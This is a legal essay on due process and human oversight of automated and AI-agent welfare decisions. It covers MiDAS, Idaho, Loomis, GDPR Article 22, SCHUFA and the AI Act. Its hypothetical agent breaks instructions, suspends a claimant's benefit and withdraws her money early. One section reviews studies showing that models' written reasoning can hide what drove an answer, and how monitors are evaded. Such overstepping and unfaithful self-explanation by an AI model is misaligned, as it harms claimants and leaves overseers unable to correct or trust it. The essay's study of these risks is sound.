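The dissenting judge argued that the state had deprived people of property as soon as MiDAS issued a finding, since the finding disqualified them and imposed the debt. Only the questionnaire came before the finding, and a jury could have found it inadequate. This better describes what happened to Patti Cahoo, who discovered a debt of $34,475 on her credit report. But the majority had to decide only whether earlier cases had made the law clear, and its answer to that narrower question is defensible.

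The *Cahoo* litigation ended without a final ruling on whether MiDAS violated due process, because the claimants dropped the rest of the case in January 2024 after settling with the contractors who had developed the software (Muyskens, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*, 2024). Claimants had more success elsewhere, including in *Bauserman*, a damages case in Michigan's state courts. A separate federal settlement formalized the end of automated fraud findings (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that only trained staff had made fraud findings since August 2015.

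Ms A's case is closer to the 2019 ruling because the agent stopped a benefit she was living on and emptied her account before she could object. An office whose agent only proposed a debt and then waited a month would be much harder to sue in the United States.

### A care budget that nobody could explain

In Idaho, software cut people's care budgets using a formula that the state would not disclose. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities there received care at home or in the community through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the state set an annual budget for each of them. An assessor interviewed the person and filled in a form about needs such as feeding and mobility. The software then started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and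 added $8,881.87 because of her living arrangements.

In their complaint, published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), the claimants allege budget cuts of as much as 42% and say the health department called its method secret. Judge Lynn Winmill blocked the reductions and rejected several versions of the department's notice. In a 2014 ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), he objected that the notice listed factors that might have affected a budget without identifying those that had. The federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that people need enough detail to prepare a response.

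In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, decided in March 2016 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, Judge Winmill held that the formula itself was so unreliable that it deprived people of their property arbitrarily. The department had started with the records of 3,512 people, but so many were wrong or incomplete that it could use only 733. It had never checked how many budgets were too low, although its own staff estimated that up to 15% were. Before the state abolished the step, staff had reconsidered the software's figures and raised 62% of the budgets they looked at.

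Winmill ordered the department to test the formula regularly, define the "health and safety" standard that decided appeals, and ensure that everyone had a competent person to help them appeal. He said he was "not requiring perfection". He also ordered that claimants be able to use the assessment booklet at hearings. The publisher objected that copying would damage its business, but he found that the risk of wrongful cuts outweighed this and that a protective order could limit the harm. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the claimants' own lawyers, Idaho had still not introduced a fair replacement when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process.

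### A secret score in front of a judge

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided less than four months after the Idaho ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of a secret method in sentencing. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and taking a vehicle without consent. The sentencing judge received a report with risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the likelihood of reoffending by comparing a defendant with group data. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its weighting of the factors as a trade secret.

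Loomis argued that he could not show a score was inaccurate without knowing how the company had calculated it. The court answered that he had seen everything the judge saw, could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the number of previous arrests, and could argue that other evidence showed the score was wrong. The sentencing judge had also explained that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court held that a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community, and required written warnings with every report. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), in the *Harvard Law Review*, lists five of these warnings, about the secrecy of the method, the tool's reliance on group data, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin, doubts about the tool's treatment of minority offenders, and its original purpose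 of helping the corrections department after sentencing.

The ruling was generous to the state. Loomis could confirm that the report listed his 12 arrests correctly, but he could not dispute how much they should count. A judge who reads the warnings learns to distrust the score but not how inaccurate it might be.

Loomis's loss is better explained by how much each outcome depended on the software than by the stakes, since he risked prison while the Idaho claimants risked their care budgets. In Idaho the software's figure became the budget, and a hearing officer could send a case back but could not change the amount. In Wisconsin a judge gave reasons that could support the sentence without the score. The evidence of error was also stronger in Idaho, where the department's own files showed that the formula often failed, whereas studies of COMPAS had conflicting results.

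Ms A's case is more like the Idaho one on both points. The agent's inference determined the outcome, and no official had independent reasons for it. *Loomis* would help the office only if a person had considered her file and could defend the suspension without relying on the agent.

### Explaining the method without publishing it

EU law gives people a right to ask for an explanation afterwards. When a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the credit agency would not properly explain the assessment.

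The Court of Justice of the European Union states in its press release that the organisation responsible for the data must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". As Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* summarises the test, the description must let the person understand which of her data was used in the decision and how. The organisation need not hand over its algorithm, because a complicated formula would not give her that understanding. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

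A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. Austria had a statute that generally denied access where a business secret was at risk, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains why that rule is contrary to EU law. Review by an authority or court seems a better answer to secrecy than a warning label, because somebody independent looks at the method. But it is seriously limited for Ms A, who has to ask for her explanation and would get it after the agent had taken the money.

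### Whether an agent's own account can serve as its reasons

Unlike MiDAS, an agent built on a language model can write a fluent explanation of why it treated 14 deposits as wages. Many such models also write out their reasoning before they act. The office could send Ms A that text, and it might read better than what a busy clerk would write.

To prepare an answer, Ms A mainly needs to know what the office thinks she did. A letter that identifies the deposits, calls them wages and cites the rule would let her respond, even if something else in the model's processing had produced that conclusion. A court is also concerned with whether anything improper, such as a foreign surname on the transfers, influenced the result. The letter helps the court with that only if it reflects what produced the output.

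Experiments from 2025 suggest that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. A surname in a bank reference could influence a model's decision in much the same way.

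In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar problem without planting anything. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another and then asked the reverse. Some models answered yes both times and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned in writing first. Stronger models did much better, but the test detects only one kind of misleading explanation.

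Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model's written reasoning is far more informative when the task is too hard to complete without it, because the text then has to contain the steps that produced the answer. If so, the agent's written calculation of the 5,600-euro debt is probably a fair record of how it reached that figure. But the agent went wrong earlier, in a snap judgment that a regular monthly transfer looks like a salary, and that judgment needed no written steps. Developers have since replaced the models used in these experiments, so an office would need to test the model it runs.

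Officials also invent respectable reasons after the event, as defenders of agents can point out, and the law responds by holding the authority to the reasons it gave. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency stated, not on better ones its lawyers think of later. A welfare office that adopted the agent's text as its own reasons could therefore lose the case if the text did not support the suspension. That would protect Ms A, but it would not expose an influence on the decision that the text left out.

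An office can test an AI agent for hidden influences in a way it cannot test a clerk. It can run the same file again with one fact changed, such as the surname or a note that the money was for the mother's care. It must repeat this enough times to allow for random variation. If the suspensions depend on the surname, the written reasons were incomplete. The results would also give Ms A the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested. The office could do this only if it had kept the records the agent saw and still had access to the same version of the model.

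### What another check is worth

Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts in the United States decide how much procedure the state owes by weighing three factors: the importance of what the person stands to lose; the risk of a wrongful loss under the present procedure and how far another safeguard would reduce it; and the government's interest, including cost. In arithmetic terms, a safeguard is worth adding if the reduction in the error rate, multiplied by the loss from each error, is greater than the safeguard's cost per case.

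Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent suspends 100,000 benefits worth €900 each and that 5% of the suspensions are wrong. Human review of every case, at €30 each, would cut the error rate to 1%. It would cost €3.0 million and prevent 4,000 wrongful suspensions, saving claimants €3.6 million, so the balance favours review. If only 2% of the suspensions were wrong, cutting the rate to 1% would prevent 1,000 of them and save claimants €0.9 million, less than a third of the cost of review. Review breaks even when it lowers the error rate by three and a third percentage points, because €30 is one thirtieth of €900.

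The answer therefore depends on the error rate, which the office may never have measured. The office could estimate it cheaply by checking 1,000 random files, which would come to €30,000 at the same cost per file. The check would find about 50 errors if the true rate were 5% and about 20 if it were 2%, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

The calculation treats €900 as the claimant's entire loss, but Cahoo alleged that she was evicted, and three of the four remaining claimants in her case went bankrupt. It also relies on an average, although the errors may fall mostly on families who pool their money. Finally, it assumes that reviewers catch mistakes. In Michigan, the state later reversed thousands of findings that an investigator had seen.

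The calculation also omits delay, and the cost of delay supports the government's case. If €900 is a month's benefit, each extra day of payments to the 95,000 people whose suspensions were correct costs about €2.9 million, nearly as much as the entire review. The office may not recover all of that money. Such costs help explain why the Supreme Court did not require a hearing before every loss of benefits.

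The invented example is also limited to reviewing every case or none. An agent can write to each claimant and read the replies at very little cost, and the office can send only the disputed cases to a person. If one claimant in ten objected, human review would cost €0.3 million. If it prevented the same 1,000 wrongful suspensions, it would be worth the money even at the 2% error rate. Automation therefore weakens the argument that asking claimants first is too expensive. This approach works less well for claimants who do not reply, who in Michigan were the people most likely to end up with a fraud finding.

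A court applying human rights treaties would not rely on this calculation alone. Costs can affect the form of a hearing but do not excuse an unfair one, and Article 6 requires states to organise their tribunals so they can meet its standards.

### What the office owed Ms A

Ms A's letter mentioned undeclared earnings and little else. By the standard of the Idaho rulings, an adequate notice would have identified her brother's 14 transfers, explained why the office regarded them as wages, shown how it calculated the debt, and told her how to object and by when. The notice should have reached her before the agent suspended anything. If she had not replied, the office should have tried to contact her some other way. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), the Supreme Court required a state to take reasonable further steps when its notice of a tax sale came back undelivered.

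If the agent broke its instructions and collected after three days, an American office could argue that prior notice had been impossible. Under *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), a remedy afterwards can be enough when the loss resulted from "random and unauthorized" conduct that the state could not have anticipated. This doctrine seems a poor fit for an office that knowingly gave an unpredictable agent access to people's accounts. The Supreme Court refused to apply it in *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), where the state had delegated a broad power, the risk of misuse was foreseeable and a prior safeguard was possible. Here, a technical block on early withdrawals would have been such a safeguard.

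An appeal depends largely on whether the tribunal decides the facts afresh. If it does, and the office has to prove that the transfers were wages, Ms A should win with a statement from her brother, even if nobody can explain the agent's mistake. The lack of an explanation would hurt her if the tribunal could only ask whether the office had acted reasonably, or if she had to prove that the software was wrong. In Michigan, according to the dissenting judge in 2023, people came to appeal hearings with no information about the findings against them, because the system was inaccessible and there were no paper copies. The agency also began sending its reasons privately to the administrative judges, and took some judges who objected off fraud appeals.

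The remaining issue is that the agent both investigates and decides, which is not automatically unfair. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a medical board to investigate a doctor and then rule on the case, because it presumed that board members were honest and could judge the evidence fairly. That presumption is about people, and it is hard to see why a court should extend it to software whose assigned goal is to recover money. A closer precedent may be *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), in which a mayor tried traffic cases. He did not keep the fines, but they provided much of the village's income, and the Court held that this made him insufficiently impartial. Ms A's agent does not keep the money it recovers either, but officials told it to find undeclared earnings and judged its work by how much money it recovered each week.

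The arrangement would probably comply with Article 6 if Ms A could then take the dispute to an independent tribunal with power to review the facts. Under the American cases, such an appeal would come too late to justify stopping the benefit she lives on. The office could separate the roles by passing the agent's findings to a second agent with no recovery target. But if both ran on the same model, the second might well make the same mistake about a brother's monthly transfer.

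## Whether there is a right to a human decision-maker

Since a second agent might repeat the first one's mistake about the brother's transfers, the office could ask an official to decide instead. Whether Ms A can insist on that depends on what she is asking for. She might claim a right to a human decision, meaning that a person decides whether to suspend her benefit. She might claim only a right to human review, meaning that software can decide but a person must reconsider the decision if she objects. Or she might accept any decision-maker, as long as the outcome is sound and she can contest it. People use "human oversight" for all three, so a government can grant human review and appear to have granted a human decision.

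### Where the law provides each right

| Right | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| A person must make the decision | GDPR Article 22, as a general rule with exceptions; Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, for adverse police decisions, also with exceptions; Article 5(3) of the European Convention and Article 9(3) of the ICCPR, for people detained on suspicion of a crime |
| A person must review the decision on request | GDPR Article 22(3); Article 22C of the UK's version of the GDPR |
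| The decision must be sound and open to challenge | Article 6 of the European Convention; Article 14 of the ICCPR; due process in the United States |

The older treaties come closest to a right to a human decision in their rules on detention. Article 5(3) of the European Convention requires the authorities to bring a suspect promptly before "a judge or other officer authorised by law". In *Schiesser v Switzerland* (1979), the Strasbourg Court held that this officer must personally hear the detainee and be able to order release. It would be very hard to read that as allowing software to act as the officer.

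Neither treaty has a comparable rule for people who lose their income. Article 6 gives Ms A the right to a hearing before a tribunal, which everyone has so far assumed is made up of people, but the hearing may come months after the money has gone. *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law* (2023), by Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, proposes filling this gap. The proposal would hardly be needed if the existing treaties already contained a general right to a human decision.

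### Article 22 step by step

In Europe, any right to a human decision-maker therefore rests mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reads "decision" broadly and does not require the mental process that the Australian majority required in *Pintarich*. "Solely" is harder to apply. European data protection authorities said in guidelines first adopted in 2017 that human involvement has to be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and a decision still falls under Article 22 if an official simply approves every result. The third condition concerns the decision's effects, and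 the refusal of a social benefit is a standard example of a legal effect. Ms A's suspension easily meets all three conditions.

Article 22 allows fully automated decisions in three situations: when one is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, and when the person has given explicit consent. A welfare office would rely on a law, because it has no contract with Ms A and she can hardly consent freely when refusing might cost her the money she lives on.

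If an organisation relies on a contract or consent to justify a solely automated decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles the person to obtain human intervention, to put her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22(3) doesn't cover decisions authorised by law, for which Article 22(2) requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person. The Court of Justice closed most of this gap in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, holding that a law authorising such decisions must provide at least the same three rights.

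A government can therefore replace the human decision with human review by passing a statute. Article 22 strongly protects people when an office starts using an agent without such a statute, as Ms A's did, but protects them much less once the legislature has passed one.

The rule is stricter for sensitive data, such as health information, which an automated decision may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This could matter to Ms A because her bank records refer to her mother's care. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal sensitive information also count as sensitive, so the office would need a law that covers health data as well as one that covers automation.

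### When a score is already the decision

*SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) is better known for its ruling on who makes a decision. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the company what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and an outline of the method but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision, because lenders decide for themselves whether to grant loans.

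The Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges were worried about a loophole. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the lender would have been unable to explain the score, and the company that could explain it would have had no duty to. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every applicant with a poor score.

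Under the ruling, the office cannot avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the agent proposes. If the official relies heavily on the agent's finding that the transfers were wages, that finding is arguably the decision. If a contractor ran the agent, the contractor would owe Ms A the protections of Article 22 directly, even though human rights treaties do not bind it.

The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. An official who rejects one in three of an agent's findings is clearly exercising judgment, but one who rejects one in a thousand may be rubber-stamping or may have a very accurate agent. The office could find out which by adding files with known errors to her queue and counting how many she catches.

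### The Uber fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, describes it as the second-largest fine ever under the GDPR. The official summary is the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated accounts when low ratings persisted. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about this. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and no court has given a final decision.

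The French regulator, CNIL, which received the complaints and worked with the Dutch authority, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations fell under Article 22 because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The deactivations affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn anything from Uber.

Uber disputes part of this. It said in a Reuters report carried by Euronext that it had never automated permanent deactivations and had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. In the report's discussion of suspected fraud, it also said that suspensions were usually brief. The figure of 126 is more relevant to the size of the fine than to whether Uber broke the rule, and it excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud.

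The Dutch authority treated even temporary suspensions of Uber drivers as significant. That helps Ms A, whose position is worse than a suspended driver's, since a driver can at least work for another app while waiting. But an office that could rely on a statute would have a defence that Uber lacked.

### A retreat in Britain and an argument in Brussels

Britain has largely replaced the right to a human decision with a right to human review. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 under the sixth set of commencement regulations, according to a table by the law firm Magrath. Another firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), says the new rules allow automated decisions with safeguards, unless the decision involves sensitive data.

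Under these articles, a British office could let its agent suspend Ms A's benefit, but it would then have to tell her about the decision, let her respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. Ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could lower the standard without a new Act. Ms A's best argument for a human decision would be that the agent used information about her mother's health.

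In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The new text would list the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the Commission was moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

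Member states resisted the change, and their first compromise draft dropped it altogether, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. An April note from the presidency, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition and moved the point about contracts into a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament also has a position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the existing Article 22 still applies. The dispute over contracts matters a great deal to banks and platforms, but it hardly affects Ms A because a welfare office would use the exception for decisions authorised by law.

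### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier systems, treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias, overriding an output and stopping the system. Article 26 requires the public body using the system to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, and to tell those affected that it is using the system. Article 86 gives a person a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision.

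None of this gives Ms A a human decision. An overseer could satisfy Article 14 by monitoring the caseload as a whole without ever opening her file. The Act is stricter about facial recognition used to identify people at a distance. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

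The oversight rules for benefit systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Digital Policy Alert dates the provisional agreement on the AI Act changes to 7 May 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved them on 16 June. The Council was due to approve them on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The right to an explanation is in a later chapter, outside the postponed sections, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is also postponed, so Ms A probably could not use the right before December 2027 either.

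### The case for a human decision

One argument for a right to a human decision-maker rests on dignity. When the office accuses Ms A of hiding earnings, it judges her as well as her bank statement. On this argument, she is entitled to be judged by someone who understands what an accusation is and what it means to run out of money. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a more precise version in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be open to judgment. Unlike an AI agent, a benefits officer could one day be a claimant. On this view, an AI agent's accuracy is not enough to justify letting it decide.

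But few claimants have ever had such a hearing. A clerk with two hundred files and a target to meet may give Ms A no more thought than the agent did. Supporters can answer that this is a reason to improve the clerk's working conditions, but it also means that a human's presence is not enough to secure dignity.

The argument from discretion is more practical. Fixed-rule software cannot leave an unusual case alone as a clerk can, which is one reason German law keeps it out of discretionary decisions. But an agent built on a language model can read a letter about a sick mother and take it into account, so the argument has lost some of its force. The agent still lacks authority to be lenient on the state's behalf. The state could give it that authority by letting it grant or continue a benefit by itself, while requiring a person for every refusal. The Law Enforcement Directive is already somewhat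 similar, because its restriction on automated decisions applies to adverse ones.

A human official can also be held answerable: she can be called as a witness, asked why she made the decision, and disciplined if she was careless. Critics reply that the head of the office can answer for the agent. That makes someone responsible, but the head has never heard of Ms A and can only describe how the system works in general. This is a poor substitute for a claimant who wants to know why 400 euros a month was counted as a wage.

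### The case against

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the most developed case against in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). In outline:

1. Supporters want a human decision because they expect it to be more accurate, fairer, better reasoned or more open to participation.
2. Human decisions often fail on all these counts. Officials have biases, tire, and give reasons that don't match their motives.
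3. A well-designed machine can sometimes do better on the same counts, and people can test it in ways they cannot test an official.
4. The law should therefore protect those interests directly, through a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality.

Good evidence supports the second and third steps in some settings. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used records of New York arrests to simulate replacing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. They estimated that the algorithm could cut crime, which in their data mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

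The first step is the weak point because the arguments from dignity and answerability do not depend on accuracy. Huq's alternative also gives an individual less than it seems to. A calibrated system is one whose confidence matches its success rate. Suppose an agent concludes that 10,000 claimants have undeclared wages and is 95% confident about each. If it is perfectly calibrated, about 500 of them have none. The office knows roughly how many mistakes it has made, but not which claimants they affect. Ms A needs someone to find out about her brother, and calibration does not provide that.

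A welfare office may be unable to tell whether its AI agent is well calibrated, because nobody learns whether a claimant who never appealed was really earning wages. In bail cases, by contrast, researchers can check whether a released defendant came back to court.

Huq's argument still refutes the claim that a human decision is always better for the person affected. It is weaker against a narrower right to have a person decide before the state takes away something a claimant lives on. That right would be worth having only if human involvement changed outcomes, which researchers can measure.

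### Robert Williams and the people who approved his arrest

In October 2018 somebody stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through facial recognition software, and one of the results was an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man living in a Detroit suburb. The state police warned in their report that the match was only an investigative lead, not grounds for an arrest.

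A Detroit detective put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked out Williams although she had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video. A magistrate signed an arrest warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. During the interview he held the still next to his face to show that he was not the man in it. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

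An analyst, a detective, a witness and a magistrate were all involved between the software's selection of Williams and his arrest, which is nominally far more human judgment than Article 22 would require. But each person relied on the one before, and none of them asked where Williams was on the day of the theft. The line-up tested only whether he looked like the thief, and the software had already selected him for that resemblance.

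Williams sued, and the settlement of June 2024 addresses this problem. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result or a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the line-up. Officers must be trained on the technology, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and the department must audit cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years, and the city paid Williams $300,000. As a settlement, it binds only Detroit and sets no precedent, but requiring independent evidence is a better safeguard than requiring another official's approval.

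### How reviewers behave in experiments

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to label data with suggestions from an AI system. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. An official who must write a justification for overruling an agent, but not for agreeing with it, has the same incentive to accept its suggestions.

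Training does not reliably solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. The trial was small, but the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

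*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) analysed a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail in about 1,900 cases. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, and replacing the judge with the score alone, or with a language model, would have made the decisions worse. These results count against Huq's argument. They are also hard to reconcile with the New York simulation, perhaps because the Wisconsin score was simple.

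*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a broader review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, explains some of the conflict. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. A benefits official who knows the claimants, or can telephone them, may well be better than an agent at telling a gift from a wage, but she doesn't have that advantage if she sees only the agent's summary.

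People do not always defer to algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third were civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show that pattern, but the researchers tested them soon after a Dutch scandal over discriminatory fraud accusations against parents who received childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

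Reviewers sometimes catch errors but often do not, and a law that requires "a human" doesn't address what determines whether they do. Ben Green reached a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after studying 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. Green would instead require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. That seems right for welfare, where testing reviewers on old files would cost little.

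### Which step the person would approve

These experiments gave reviewers one piece of advice at a time, but an agent may take hundreds of steps in a case. Suppose Ms A's agent took 240 steps, in which it opened bank and employer records, compared dates, searched for the brother's name, labelled 14 deposits as wages, calculated a debt, suspended the benefit, wrote a letter and withdrew the money.

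If an official had to approve all 240 steps, she would soon stop reading them. There is some evidence of this from programmers who use AI agents. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. The figure does not prove carelessness, because most requests may have been harmless. But *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, another Anthropic study from that year, found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving steps to watching and stepping in. That approach works better for programming, where a bad change is usually easy to undo, than for decisions about someone's rent money.

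The office could instead ask for approval only at the end, before the agent withdraws the money. This is the most natural reading of "human in the loop", but it would probably not protect Ms A. The official would see a file stating that she had 5,600 euros in undeclared wages. The arithmetic would be correct, but the agent had mislabelled the deposits earlier, and the file might present that label as a fact. Her suspension would also have already taken effect.

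A person needs to decide whether the transfers were wages and what to do about it. But an agent may not treat this as a separate step. It may simply start referring to "salary payments" at step 90, without ever asking a question that an official could answer. So the office cannot rely on the agent to decide when to consult someone. It must make its payment system block any suspension or withdrawal unless a named official has recorded a finding about the disputed transfers and a reason for acting on it.

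That official should see the deposits themselves and Ms A's reply, not only the agent's account, and should write down her own view before she sees the agent's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested similar techniques on 199 people, including requiring them to decide before they saw the AI's answer. The techniques reduced overreliance on wrong answers more than explanations did, though participants liked them less.

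She would also need time. With two hundred files in an eight-hour day, she has two minutes and 24 seconds for each, less than half the length of the phone call that would have cleared Ms A. If the office will not pay for the staff time to make such calls, a person is involved but does not really make the decision, and under *SCHUFA* a court could well treat the agent's finding as the decision.

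## Rights whose breach depends on intention

Ms A's complaints so far do not depend on what anyone at the welfare office was thinking, because state responsibility does not generally require fault. But the definitions of a few rights include a state of mind. If no official had that state of mind, and software cannot have one, the state might cause the harm that such a right forbids without breaching it.

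### Rights that include a state of mind

Torture is the clearest example. Article 1 of the UN Convention against Torture covers severe physical or mental suffering that someone intentionally inflicts, either for a purpose such as getting a confession or punishing or intimidating a person, or for a discriminatory reason. A public official, or someone else acting in an official capacity, must inflict the suffering, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it.

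Suppose a prison uses an AI agent to assign cells, and officials tell it to reduce assaults. The agent keeps a detainee alone in an unlit cell for two months. He would have a good claim under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. In *Peers v Greece* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that prison conditions can be degrading even if nobody meant to humiliate the prisoner. A finding of torture would be much harder to get, because the Court reserves that term for deliberate treatment that causes very serious and cruel suffering. The distinction matters because the UN Convention against Torture requires states to make torture a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects found on their territory, while its duties on lesser ill-treatment are weaker.

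How much harder it would be depends on how a court looks for intention. The Committee against Torture, which monitors the convention, calls in its General Comment No. 2 (2008) for an objective judgment of the circumstances rather than an inquiry into the perpetrator's motives. American courts are stricter. In *Auguste v. Ridge* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled on the case of a man facing deportation to Haiti and detention there in appalling conditions. It found no torture because Haitian officials, although they knew about the conditions, did not specifically intend to cause severe suffering. If a prison left an agent's isolation order in place after a doctor had reported its effects, the Committee's approach could support a finding of torture, but the American approach probably could not.

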